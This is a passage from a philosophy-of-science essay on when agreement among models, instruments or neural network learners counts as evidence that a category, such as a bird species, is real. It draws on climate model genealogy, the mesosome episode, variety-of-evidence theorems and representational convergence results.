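Anthropologists faced this problem in 1888, when Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs among some 350 peoples. In 65 of them, a husband lived permanently with his wife's family. Tylor calculated that about nine of these 65 would also practice ceremonial avoidance between the husband and his in-laws if the two customs were unrelated. He counted fourteen and concluded that the customs were connected.

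Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting, asked how independent these peoples were of each other. Some might have taken their customs from a common source, which would make them copies of one case. If six of the fourteen were descended from a single people that had both customs, they would count as one case, leaving nine in total, and most of the surplus would disappear. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem.

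Ruth Mace and Mark Pagel's 1994 remedy was to place the peoples on a family tree, which can be based on their languages, and count how many times the customs arose together on separate branches. The same idea applies to learners. Ten chatbots adapted from one base model probably inherited most of their categories from it, so their agreement on a category is closer to one case than to ten. A family tree helps less when customs spread between neighbours, and something similar happens among learners, since developers often train one model on text written by another.

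Climate models are often built from earlier ones. The Norwegian model NorESM was developed from an American one, and the Australian model ACCESS took its atmosphere component from the British Met Office. In *Climate model genealogy* (2011), David Masson and Reto Knutti grouped models by how similar their simulated temperatures and rainfall were. Models from the same centre or with shared code tended to be close together on the resulting tree. In the same year, Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated that a set of 24 climate models was equivalent to only 7.5 to 9 independent ones. Even models with no code in common may share an error, since their builders rely on the same physics and many of the same observations.

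Lloyd has defended agreement among climate models as an empirical strength, while acknowledging that most philosophers of science do not count robustness as confirmation. Some defenders of robustness argue that agreement among models is a case of varied evidence, which is supposed to count for more under probability theory. James Justus examined this argument for large models of ecosystems and the global climate, and rejected it. The likelihood ratio is certainly difficult to apply to such a collection, because it requires a figure for how often the models would agree on a false result. Counting the existing models does not provide that figure, since research centres did not draw them at random from all the possible ones.

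Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, explains why agreement among models differs from agreement among instruments. If several bathroom scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the person's real weight can explain the readings, because it caused them. Climate models have no such causal link to the facts they predict, so the truth of a prediction does not by itself explain why the models agree.

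Trained networks are in a better position than Harris's models, because the birds affected the photographs, which in turn affected the networks' representations. A real division between species could therefore explain why the networks agree. But as Harris notes, the argument about the scales also assumes that the scales share no systematic error, and networks trained on the same photographs may well share one.

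### Which shared assumptions matter

Stegenga and Menon, like Eronen, object only to shared assumptions that have a real chance of being wrong. For example, two microscopes may both depend on the wave theory of light, but that theory is very well established. In the bird example, *c* corresponds to the chance that a shared assumption is wrong. If the learners share ten things that could each mislead them, *c* is the chance that at least one of those things does.

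The history of the *mesosome* shows that seemingly varied methods can depend on one assumption. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists believed they had found a new structure inside bacteria. They saw it in more than one species, using both electron and light microscopes and several techniques to preserve the cells. Biochemists purified it and tested its function. Most scientists later concluded that mesosomes were artefacts, partly because new ways of preserving bacteria gave different results. Stegenga and Menon trace the false agreement to a shared technique for preparing the samples, so varying only the microscope could not have exposed the error.

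A conclusion can be true even when all the evidence for it shares a weakness. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty reported that DNA was the substance that could turn harmless pneumonia bacteria into dangerous ones. They had six kinds of evidence, including the substance's chemical composition, molecular weight and absorption of ultraviolet light, and the fact that an enzyme which breaks down DNA made it inactive. Critics replied that all six tests used samples purified in the same way, and that up to 5 per cent of the material could be protein without the chemical tests detecting it, so the active ingredient might have been the protein. Avery and his colleagues were right about DNA, but the criticism was fair, because the shared purification method made the six tests weaker evidence than they seemed.

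Training networks with different architectures on the same photographs is like examining the same prepared sample with different microscopes.

### When the evidence conflicts although each report agrees

Using different materials and theories, which Stegenga and Menon call *ontic independence*, does not guarantee conditional independence. They illustrate this with an invented murder case. Half the suspects are from La Jolla. The detective finds a blond hair and some type A blood, both of which must be the murderer's. Of the suspects from La Jolla, 60 per cent are blond and 60 per cent have type A blood, while both figures are 40 per cent for the other suspects. Each clue on its own therefore raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50 to 60 per cent.

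But only 20 per cent of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40 per cent of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33 per cent. A detective who assumed conditional independence would multiply the two ratios of 1.5 and get 69 per cent. The dependence comes from how the features are distributed among the suspects, not from a flaw in the hair and blood tests or a questionable assumption they share.

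Stegenga and Menon do not claim that such cases are common in science, and this one is contrived. But it shows that inspecting the instruments is not enough to establish that their reports are conditionally independent. Although a camera and a microphone have very different faults, the independence of their reports also depends on how plumage and song are correlated in real species and in false ones.

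### Whether more variety always helps

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, found that results from two independent instruments are not always better evidence than the same results from one instrument used twice. In a simplified version of their model, an instrument is reliable with probability *r*, and then always reports the truth. Otherwise it gives a positive report with probability *a*, whatever the truth is.

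Take *r* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.1. A single positive report has a probability of 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28 if the hypothesis is true and 0.08 if it is false, which gives a ratio of 3.5. Positive reports from two independent instruments give 3.5², or about 12. Two from the same instrument give

(0.2 + 0.1² × 0.8) / (0.1² × 0.8) = 26

The repeated test is better evidence because a coin that comes up positive one time in ten rarely does so twice in a row. The second positive report therefore suggests that the instrument is reliable, which makes the first report more credible too. The reversal occurs whenever (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) is greater than 0.5, so it requires an instrument that is more likely unreliable than reliable.

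Claveau (2013) objected in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that scientific instruments seldom go wrong in this way. An economist who calculates a misleading correlation and then reruns the same command on the same data will get the same misleading result. Claveau therefore gave unreliable instruments a fixed bias towards one answer. With the numbers above, two reports from a single instrument then have a ratio of 3.5, the same as one report, while two reports from independent instruments still have a ratio of about 12.

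Claveau's main example is the OPERA experiment, which in 2011 appeared to detect neutrinos travelling faster than light. People suspected a fault in the equipment, so repeating the experiment with it would have convinced few of them. Another group, ICARUS, measured neutrinos from the same beam with a different detector. Its result was only partly independent of OPERA's, but it did not depend on OPERA's detector, where the fault turned out to be.

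Neural networks can go wrong in both ways. A network may divide birds into two groups only because of its random starting values, and the division will then probably disappear when the network is retrained from new values. If the division reappears, luck becomes a less likely explanation, much as Bovens and Hartmann's model would predict. But if the network divides the birds by the snow in the background, it will probably do so after every retraining, and Claveau's model is the better guide.

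Claveau also examined partly independent instruments. With these, a small increase in independence can sometimes weaken the support for a hypothesis, but only if each instrument is at least 82 per cent likely to be unreliable. Philosophers dispute his measure of partial independence, and these cases disappear under at least one alternative.

Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found exceptions that are harder to dismiss. They took into account that scientists usually test a consequence of a hypothesis rather than the hypothesis itself. One set of their numbers fits a version of the bird example. Suppose a real boundary between species shows up in the birds' plumage 33 per cent of the time, and separately in their song 33 per cent of the time. A false boundary shows up in each 1 per cent of the time. The same ornithologist prepares the photographs and the recordings.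 He is reliable with probability 0.75. With probability of about 0.08 he is biased towards dividing the birds, and then the division will appear in his material whether or not it is real.

If the probability of a real boundary starts at 50 per cent, finding a division in the photographs raises it to 79 per cent. Finding the same division in the recordings then lowers it to 67 per cent, because a real boundary would show up in both plumage and song only about one time in nine, while a biased ornithologist would produce it in both every time. The probability that he is biased rises from 8 per cent to 39 per cent after the photographs, and to 67 per cent after the recordings.

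If a second ornithologist, no more reliable than the first but independent of him, had prepared the recordings, the same two results would have raised the probability of a real boundary to 93 per cent. Claveau and Grenier prove that, in their model, moving from fully shared to fully independent reliability always strengthens the support. Testing a different consequence is less dependable. For about 28 per cent of the combinations of values they considered, making the consequences slightly more independent did not strengthen the support. They caution against reading such percentages as probabilities, since some combinations may be far more common in practice than others. They conclude that the value of varied evidence is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

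The exact conditions for these exceptions may not carry over to neural networks. Osimani and Landes's *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* shows that the results depend on how a model represents unreliability. In the models of Bovens and Hartmann and of Claveau, an unreliable instrument gives no information about the hypothesis. A network that relies partly on snow may still respond to the shape of a bird's beak, so its output gives some information even when it is biased.

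Stegenga and Menon conclude from the mathematics that conditional independence guarantees that a further favourable report adds some support, but that this does not come close to showing that the thing is real. Experimenters would also find it hard to know that the condition holds, because they would have to know how the reports depend on each other when the hypothesis is false. Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, goes further and denies that probabilistic independence is what makes evidence diverse in actual cases of robustness analysis. In the bird example, at least, the researcher will make more progress by finding photographs without snow than by trying to estimate *c*.

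## Choosing variations that rule out rival explanations

Photographs without snow would help the researcher test whether her learners have been sorting the birds by the snow behind them. If they have, a new learner trained on these photographs should not find the division, but if there really are two species, it should. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) turned this idea into a general account, in which a new method adds useful variety when some rival explanation accounts for all the agreement so far but predicts that the new method will give a different result. Other differences between the methods hardly matter.

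### Brown's pollen

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown looked through a microscope at pollen from *Clarkia pulchella* suspended in water and saw that the grains kept moving. He checked that neither currents nor evaporation was the cause. The grains of this plant are unusually large and cylindrical, so he wondered whether their shape was responsible, but pollen of other shapes moved too. The cause might also have been a sexual drive in pollen or some vital force in living matter, so Brown ground up minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx. The powder moved just as the pollen had.

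Over the following decades physicists changed the liquid, the container, the lighting and the way they suspended the particles, but the motion persisted. It varied with particle size and the liquid's temperature, as expected if the liquid's molecules were hitting the particles. Einstein worked out that explanation in 1905, and Perrin, after reviewing the experiments, concluded that the motion had to come from inside the liquid.

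These experiments were far from independent. The pollen and powdered rock experiments used the same water, microscope and lamp, so a fault in one would probably have affected the other. Schupbach nevertheless sees no reason to think Perrin's argument would have been stronger if the experiments had been less alike. Rock was the right thing to try after pollen because rock is not alive, so life could not explain its motion.

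Learners can also fail the test of conditional independence without anything being wrong. Suppose the birds really are two species. If one network finds the division, the researcher learns that the difference shows up in photographs, and she should be more confident that the next network will find it too. Harris made a similar point in 2021 about models that share a core assumption. Even someone who already knows that the models' conclusion is true will learn from the first model what to expect of the second.

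### The five conditions

To state the account exactly, let *R* be the result, *R*ₙ its detection by the *n*th method, *H* the hypothesis that scientists hope to support, and *H*′ a rival. Schupbach lists five conditions:

1. *Past detections.* The first *n* − 1 methods have all detected *R*. Call these detections *E*.
2. *Success.* *H* explains *E*, and so does *H*′.
3. *Competition.* Either *H* and *H*′ cannot both be true, or *H* no longer explains *E* once someone has accepted *H*′.
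4. *Discrimination.* Given *E*, *H* would strongly explain the *n*th method's detecting *R*, and *H*′ would strongly explain its failing to do so.
5. *New detection.* The *n*th method detects *R*.

A set of methods is diverse to the extent that we can order their detections so that each one distinguishes *H* from a rival that the earlier ones had not ruled out. Diversity is therefore relative to a hypothesis and its rivals, so two microscopes might be diverse for one question and not for another.

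To make "explains" precise, Schupbach uses a measure that he developed with Jan Sprenger:

power(*e*, *h*) = [*p*(*h*|*e*) − *p*(*h*|not *e*)] / [*p*(*h*|*e*) + *p*(*h*|not *e*)]

The measure power(*e*, *h*) captures how much *h* reduces the surprise of *e*, which is only part of what people ordinarily mean by an explanation. It runs from −1 to 1, and *h* explains *e* if the value is above zero. The success condition requires that power(*E*, *H*) and power(*E*, *H*′) both be positive. The competition condition requires either that *p*(*H* and *H*′) = 0 or that power(*E*, *H*), calculated assuming *H*′ is true, be zero or less. The discrimination condition requires that power(*R*ₙ, *H*) and power(not *R*ₙ, *H*′), both calculated given *E*, be close to 1.

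The second kind of competition matters for the birds. There could be two species even if the learners are telling the birds apart by the snow, so the hypotheses are compatible. But if we accept that the learners are using the snow, their agreement no longer gives us any reason to infer two species.

Schupbach proves that Success and Discrimination together make *p*(*R*ₙ|*H* and *E*) close to 1 and *p*(*R*ₙ|*H*′ and *E*) close to 0, so a new detection practically eliminates *H*′. If *H* and *H*′ exclude each other, and *C* stands for every other possibility, the probability of *H* is multiplied by about

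[*p*(*H*)*p*(*E*|*H*) + *p*(*H*′)*p*(*E*|*H*′) + *p*(*C*)*p*(*E*|*C*)] / [*p*(*H*)*p*(*E*|*H*) + *p*(*C*)*p*(*E* and *R*ₙ|*C*)]

The term for *H*′ has dropped out of the denominator. The gain therefore depends on how plausible the rival was to begin with and how well it fitted the earlier evidence.

Ruling out a rival explanation supports the favoured one more when the rival was probable to begin with. Suppose several learners have agreed, and the researcher gives 40 per cent to two species, 40 per cent to a single species that the learners have divided by the snow, and 20 per cent to everything else. A learner trained without snow then finds the same division, which rules out the snow explanation. If the remaining possibilities all predicted this result equally well, the probability of two species rises to 0.40 / 0.60, or 67 per cent. If she had given the snow only 5 per cent and everything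 else 55, it would have risen from 40 to just 42 per cent.

The 20 per cent allotted to everything else in the calculation includes explanations that nobody has thought of, so the researcher cannot design a test to rule them out.

### Mesosomes

Biologists once mistook mesosomes, which are bag-shaped membranes, for real parts of bacteria. The rival explanation was that preparing the samples produced them. An electron microscope works in a vacuum, so cells have to be preserved and dried before they can be viewed. The usual methods began by soaking the bacteria in a chemical fixative such as osmium tetroxide. If the fixative made the cell's outer membrane fold inwards, mesosomes would appear in every fixed cell, whatever the microscope or species. Agreement across microscopes and species was therefore as probable on this explanation as on the hypothesis that mesosomes were real.

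The useful variation was to leave out the fixative. Biologists froze bacteria rapidly, cracked them open and examined the broken surfaces, and found few or no mesosomes. When they fixed the cells before freezing them, mesosomes appeared again. The second comparison matters because freezing might have destroyed a real structure. Since mesosomes survived freezing in fixed cells, it is more likely that the fixative produced them.

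Philosophers disagree about what to conclude from the episode. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that robustness had failed as a test of what is real, since biologists had spent 15 years interpreting electron micrographs of a structure they later decided was not real. Culp, in *Defending Robustness*, replied that the reasoning works if biologists consider the whole body of evidence, because several techniques agreed that mesosomes were absent from unfixed cells. Robert Hudson answered Culp in 1999. He argued that the biologists had asked which procedure was reliable, found reasons to distrust the fixative, and accepted the better procedure's results, rather than weighing one set of agreeing techniques against another.

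Hudson is right that counting techniques could not have settled the matter, since many techniques supported mesosomes too. But the biologists had good reason to distrust the fixative, partly because they had compared cells with and without it. That comparison is robustness analysis as Schupbach describes it, although here the last condition failed and the rival explanation was not ruled out. His account explains why one well-chosen preparation could outweigh years of agreement, and both sides of the dispute can accept that.

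### From experiments to models and learners

Schupbach claims that his account applies to mathematical models as well as it does to experiments. For the Volterra principle, the rival explanations are the false assumptions in each model, and a model in which prey can hide rules out one of them.

Eric Winsberg extended the account to climate models in 2018. Suppose a simulation puts climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, above 2 °C. The result may be an artefact of the coarse grid into which the model divides the atmosphere, so the modellers halve the grid spacing and run the model again. The result may also come from the approximate formula used for clouds, which are too small for the grid to represent, so they try a different formula.

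Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts that the five conditions fit Brownian motion but doubts that they transfer so easily. Moving molecules can explain why rock dust moves in water, but a real climate sensitivity above 2 °C can't by itself explain why two computer programs both give a figure above 2 °C, because the programs don't detect the real climate's response. An explanation of their agreement must also include the claim that both models are adequate for finding this out, and not by luck.

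Harris then argues that a modeller with two incompatible cloud formulas can never satisfy the conditions. If he thinks at most one can be adequate, the longer hypothesis has a probability of zero. If he thinks the difference between them is irrelevant, he already expects both models to give the same answer, so no rival predicts disagreement. If he cannot decide between these two views, she holds that he is no better off, because he knows one of the two problems applies.

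She illustrates this with a murder inquiry. In Room A, at most one person witnessed the murder. In Room B, either everyone did or nobody did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer, so a second person who names the same suspect adds no evidence. A second matching answer in Room A does add evidence, even though the two people cannot both be witnesses, because the more people name the same suspect, the more likely it is that the real witness has named him. Schupbach's conditions do not cover Room A, so they leave out at least one way agreement can be evidence.

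However, the step about the undecided modeller looks mistaken. Someone who doesn't know whether a coin has two heads or two tails has to allow for both results, although neither coin could produce both. Similarly, the undecided modeller gives some probability to the hypothesis that both models are adequate, and some to the rival hypothesis that the first model's result depended on its cloud formula. The first hypothesis predicts agreement and the rival predicts disagreement, so the conditions can hold after all.

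Suppose he thinks the choice of formula is as likely to matter as not, and that the models would agree half the time if it does. Their agreement then raises the probability that the choice doesn't matter from a half to two thirds. Harris is still right that the agreement may reveal little about the climate, since two models that always agree may both be wrong.

Harris's first objection applies less to trained networks, since the birds affected them through the photographs. Explaining a network's report still requires saying both that there are two species and that the network responds to the difference between them, as Harris says of a bathroom scale. Incompatible assumptions are also less of a problem. Two architectures can both be adequate because neither is a description of birds, whereas two cloud formulas describe clouds in conflicting ways.

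Room B is the greater danger for learners. Whether the photographs show a difference between species or only a difference in snow, ten networks trained on them will probably all pick it up. If researchers have already established that networks with different architectures converge when trained on the same data, training one more will teach them hardly anything about the birds, because they can roughly predict its output.

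Harris also considers a different defence of agreement, based on Room A. On this defence, as more models agree, at least one of them is more likely to be adequate, whether or not anyone can explain why the rest agree with it. She notes that this works only if the models cover the range of plausible possibilities reasonably well. Collections of learners don't meet this condition, because nearly all the learners are neural networks trained in much the same way.

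### Six rivals to a real category

Using this account, the researcher can plan her comparisons by listing whatever else could have made her learners agree and looking for a variation that would remove each rival explanation. One rival in the table is the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. It is almost always a form of gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error.

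| Rival explanation of the agreement | Variation that would remove it | Result the rival predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data: snow marks the mountain birds in every photograph | Train a learner on a new collection with the same backgrounds for both groups | The new learner does not find the division |
| Human selection: photographers preferred birds that looked typical of one group or the other | Use automatic cameras at fixed sites and keep every picture | Intermediate birds appear and the gap between the groups closes |
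| Shared objective: every learner had to predict the same species names | Train a learner to fill in hidden parts of the pictures | The groups merge, or the birds divide along another line |
| Shared wiring: the layers respond mainly to small patches and exaggerate slight differences in texture | Use a network with another arrangement, or a learner that is not a neural network | Only learners with the original wiring find the division |
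| Shared optimiser: gradient descent favours this division over others that fit the data equally well | Fit the weights by another procedure, such as keeping the best of many randomly altered copies | Networks that fit the data equally well lack the division |
| Similarity measure: the formula gives high scores to almost any two learners | Score untrained networks too, and try a second formula | Untrained networks score about as high, or the second formula gives a low score |

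The agreement should survive each of these changes if the category is real and the new learner can detect it. The best variation therefore removes what the rival explanation depends on and leaves the category as easy to detect as before. Switching from photographs to recordings of song would remove the snow, but if distinct species often sing alike, a learner's failure to tell the songs apart would not be evidence against a real boundary. Black-and-white photographs would be a poor choice for the same reason if the species differ only in colour.

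The researcher also has to describe the rival explanation broadly enough. If she describes it as the learners responding to snow, a learner that uses only sound recordings seems to rule it out, but wind in the mountain recordings could produce the same false division. She should have considered that the learners may be responding to where the birds live. She could rule this out by photographing and recording birds from both groups in the same aviary.

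Some of these changes are much easier to make than others. Anyone with the original photographs can train a differently wired network on them, while an unselected set of pictures may take years to collect. Comparisons therefore tend to fall in the row for wiring, and agreement there does not rule out the explanations in the rows for data and human selection. Even a new collection of photographs may rule out only the snow as an explanation, if the people who take them have learned from the same field guide which birds are typical.

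Ryan O'Loughlin has objected that climate models differ in so many ways at once that comparing them cannot eliminate one specific rival explanation. Learners often differ in many ways at once too, but this causes more trouble when they disagree than when they agree. Suppose a new learner has different data, a different objective and a different architecture from the earlier ones, and it still finds the division. That result counts against any rival that attributed the division to the data, objective or architecture the earlier learners shared. If the new learner doesn't find the division, the researcher can't tell which change was responsible and has to make the changes one at a time. It can therefore be efficient to start with a learner that differs in all three ways, and to make single changes only if it fails to find the division.

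### Campbell and Fiske's test

Most of the rivals in the table concern one division at a time. Learners can also agree because something raises or lowers their scores for every category at once. Psychologists met this problem in personality tests, where a teacher who likes a pupil may rate the pupil highly on everything. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to detect it. Psychologists should measure several traits by several methods and tabulate all the correlations. They should then check four things:

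1. Different methods give clearly correlated scores for the same trait.
2. These correlations are higher than those between different traits measured by different methods.
3. They are also higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The pattern of correlations among the traits is the same whichever methods produced it.

The first requirement is the usual test of agreement. The other three check that the methods can tell one trait from another.

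Real tests often fail the third. In a 1937 study of rats, E. E. Anderson measured hunger and thirst with two devices: an obstruction box, where a rat has to cross a barrier to reach what it wants, and an activity wheel. The two measures of hunger correlated at 0.48. But on the wheel alone, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87, about as high as repeated measurements of the same drive. The wheel apparently measured how active each rat was more than how hungry or thirsty it was.

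An earlier study compared pupils' ratings of their classmates with a word-association test. Ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while the two measures of courtesy correlated at only 0.13. Campbell and Fiske observe that published studies seldom reported enough traits and methods for anyone to notice such failures.

With learners, categories replace traits and learners replace methods. Suppose one learner is given photographs of several hundred birds and another is given recordings of the same birds. Each learner gives every bird two scores, one for belonging to the mountain species and one for being young. The correlations below are invented.

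| | Photographs, mountain | Photographs, young | Recordings, mountain | Recordings, young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, mountain | – | | | |
| Photographs, young | 0.78 | – | | |
| Recordings, mountain | 0.52 | 0.47 | – | |
| Recordings, young | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.73 | – |

The matrix fails the third requirement because the two different categories correlate more strongly within each learner (0.78 for the photograph learner and 0.73 for the recording learner) than either category does across the learners (0.52 for the mountain species and 0.50 for youth). The learners still agree fairly well, so a researcher who looked only at the correlations across learners might well conclude that both categories are real.

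It barely passes the second. The photograph learner's mountain score predicts the recording learner's youth score (0.46) almost as well as it predicts that learner's mountain score (0.52). On average, agreement on the same category exceeds agreement across categories by less than 0.05. Perhaps a bird near the equipment gives a large picture and a clear recording, and both learners score everything higher when the input is clear.

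A category can fail the third requirement and still be real. Young birds might be more common in the mountains, for example, which would also raise the correlations between categories. The researcher can guard against this by choosing a sample with the same share of young birds in the mountain group and the other group. Campbell and Fiske also allow for methods that are not fully independent. They then look at *relative validity*, the amount by which agreement on the same trait exceeds agreement on different traits. In the matrix above, that amount is close to zero.

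The same logic applies to explanations of deep neural networks. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, argue that methods for explaining networks should give similar explanations of the same network and different explanations of different ones. They cite an experiment on saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's output. The maps for trained networks were strikingly similar to those for untrained networks with random weights. If several kinds of map agree on a trained network but would have looked much the same before training, their agreement is little evidence of what the network has learned. For the same reason, untrained networks are also a useful control when researchers compare representations.

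Campbell and Fiske's test detects influences that affect many categories at once, such as the distance to the bird, but it can miss those that affect only one. For example, snow in the photographs and wind in the recordings would raise the correlation between the two mountain scores without changing the scores for youth. The scores could then meet all four requirements even if the species does not exist.

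## Theorems that predict agreement, and what they assume

Snow and wind are particular to one dataset, and a patient researcher can remove them. Some agreement among learners has a more general cause. Several theorems show that, under certain assumptions, learners must end up with matching representations whatever the photographs contain. If the bird learners are certain to agree whether there are two species or only one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and their agreement should not change the researcher's mind. A theorem gives her reason to discount the agreement only if its assumptions are at least roughly true of her learners.

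### Sensors that lose no information

Huh and colleagues set their argument for the Platonic hypothesis in an idealised world, a series of separate events that sensors turn into observations such as pictures or words. They assume that each sensor is one-to-one, so it always gives the same observation for the same event and different observations for different events.

The learner in the argument is contrastive, which means that it learns by telling two kinds of pairs apart. A positive pair is two observations that occurred close together in time, and a negative pair is two observations drawn separately from the whole record. The learner gives each observation a vector and uses the inner product of two vectors to estimate the log odds that the pair is positive. Let *P*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that a positive pair consists of *a* and *b*, and let *q* be the share of positive pairs in training.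 The best possible estimate is then

log [*qP*(*a*, *b*) / ((1 − *q*)*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))] = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))] + constant

The first term on the right is the *pointwise mutual information* of *a* and *b*. It is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance, and negative if less often. A perfectly trained learner's kernel is therefore a table of pointwise mutual information, with the same constant added to every entry. One-to-one sensors relabel the events without changing their probabilities, so a learner that receives pictures and one that receives sounds arrive at the same table.

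Suppose the events include rain, an open umbrella and an open parasol, each with probability 0.1. Rain and an umbrella occur together with probability 0.05, and rain and a parasol with probability 0.002. Using natural logarithms, the table has these entries:

rain and umbrella: log (0.05 / 0.01) = 1.61

rain and parasol: log (0.002 / 0.01) = −1.61

A sensor that cannot tell umbrellas from parasols registers both as one event, which has probability 0.2 and occurs together with rain with probability 0.052. The two entries in the table become one, log (0.052 / 0.02) = 0.96. A learner with this sensor finds a moderate link between rain and umbrella-like objects, and its table no longer matches that of a learner whose sensor can tell the two apart. But two learners that both have the less precise sensor will agree perfectly.

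Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real sensors lose information. A photograph can't convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a description can't convey everything about a solar eclipse. They suggest that in such cases two representations will align only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share. In a preliminary test, they had a language model shorten detailed captions to various lengths, and the longer captions gave better alignment with vision models.

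The argument also assumes, less obviously, that both learners observe the same events equally often. If the pictures come from a city where people carry umbrellas against the sun and the text comes from a rainy one, the tables will differ even if both sensors are perfect.

Huh and colleagues tested the argument on real colour data. They sampled 300,000 pairs of nearby pixels from small photographs, calculated the pointwise mutual information of their colours, and arranged the colours in three dimensions so that those with high mutual information lay close together. They made similar arrangements of 20 colour words from the representations of two language models. All of these arrangements roughly matched a standard colour space in which equal distances represent colour differences that look about equal to people. So pictures and text seem to carry similar information about colour. However,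 cameras record colour through filters chosen to suit human eyes, and people chose the colour words. Most birds have a fourth type of colour receptor, so the arrangement might not suit them.

The agreement this theorem predicts is evidence about the distribution of the learners' data if they share a sensor, and about how often events in the world occur together if their sensors differ and lose no information. Even then, it isn't evidence that any category is natural, because every world has a table of pointwise mutual information, including a world whose events form no groups, and learners could agree on that table too. To find out whether umbrellas and parasols belong in separate categories, a researcher has to look at the entries in the table, not just at whether two learners share it.

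Huh and colleagues present this table as only one candidate for what networks are converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus on what the "Platonic object" is. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) formalises the hypothesis by assuming that a single hidden space generates every kind of observation. Agreement between learners can't then be used to prove that this common source exists, because the framework already assumes it.

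### Concepts that translate between models

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes no assumption about how learners train. Its two agents, Alice and Bob, are ideal reasoners who each have a probabilistic model of the same two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each model explains the observations with a *latent variable*, a quantity that the agent infers but does not observe. Two models can make identical predictions with very different latents, a problem associated with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent has a counterpart in Bob's model.

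Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in a sealed container. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated portions of the gas. The temperature then meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- *Mediation.* Given the latent, the observations are independent. Once Alice knows the temperature, the molecules in one portion tell her nothing more about those in the other.
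- *Redundancy.* Each observation on its own is enough to determine the latent. Alice can work out the temperature from either portion.

A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observations, and each has a latent that mediates between those observations. The theorem states that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of whichever mediating latent Bob uses if and only if hers is natural.

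The proof starts from the fact that Bob's latent mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂, so any information they share must pass through it. Alice can work out a natural latent from either observation, so it is part of that shared information, and Bob's latent must determine it. For the converse, suppose Alice's latent must be a function of any mediating latent Bob uses. Bob can use *X*₁ itself, because *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once *X*₁ is known, so Alice must be able to work out her latent from *X*₁ alone. The same argument applies to *X*₂, so her latent must be redundant.

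The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The majority result, heads or tails, is nearly always the same in both batches. If every bias was equally likely at the start, knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. The bias mediates between the batches, so Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

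For the birds, *X*₁ could be plumage and *X*₂ song. If each of two species has its own plumage and song, and variations in plumage and song are unrelated within a species, then the species is a natural latent. Any two ideal reasoners who make the same predictions about plumage and song will both have the information needed to tell the species apart.

But the conditions concern only the distribution of the observations, so an artefact can meet them too. Suppose there is only one species, and the ornithologist took one camera and recorder to the mountains and another pair to the coast. If the mountain camera gives its pictures a slight tint and the mountain recorder adds a hum, his choice of equipment is a natural latent between the pictures and the recordings. Alice and Bob could both recover it, although it has nothing to do with birds.

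The theorem relies heavily on the premise that Alice and Bob agree about the observations. It doesn't explain how they came to agree, and it doesn't require their probabilities to be correct. The translation it predicts is therefore evidence about the data distribution, and is evidence about the world only if there is independent reason to think that the observations reflect the world accurately.

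Natural latents also don't always exist. The heights of fathers and sons are correlated, but no useful quantity can be determined exactly from either height alone. Alice might explain the correlation by genes and Bob by diet, and nothing guarantees that one explanation translates into the other. The natural abstraction hypothesis also depends on natural latents being common in the world, a claim about physics and biology that the theorem can't establish.

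Even where a natural latent exists, the theorem guarantees a weaker kind of agreement than researchers usually mean. If Bob uses a whole photograph as his latent, the photograph determines the species, but he may still represent a mountain bird as most similar to a coastal bird in the same pose. Wentworth and Lorell have an intuition, which they do not prove, that systems with limited capacity will tend to represent the natural latent itself because it is the smallest latent that mediates.

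### When equal predictions fix the representation

A different line of research does concern the vectors inside neural networks. It asks whether a model is *identifiable*, meaning that its predictions determine its internal quantities. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied networks that choose an answer *y* for an input *x* with probability

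*p*(*y*|*x*) = exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*′))

Here *f*(*x*) is the representation of the input, *g*(*y*) is a vector for the answer, and the sum runs over all possible answers *y*′. In a language model, *x* is the text so far and *y* is the next word or part of a word. This family includes GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and many image classifiers.

Roeder and colleagues prove that if two such networks assign the same probabilities to every answer for every input, their representations are related by an invertible linear map, *f*′(*x*) = *Af*(*x*). To see why, compare two possible answers. The sum cancels, which leaves

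log [*p*(*y*₁|*x*) / *p*(*y*₂|*x*)] = (*g*(*y*₁) − *g*(*y*₂)) · *f*(*x*)

The left side is the same for both networks. If the representation has *M* numbers, then *M* suitable pairs of answers give *M* linear equations, which are enough to calculate one network's representation from the other's. The proof therefore needs at least *M* + 1 possible answers, and their vectors must not all lie in a smaller subspace. GPT-2 has enough answers, with about 50,000 of them and around a thousand numbers in its representation.

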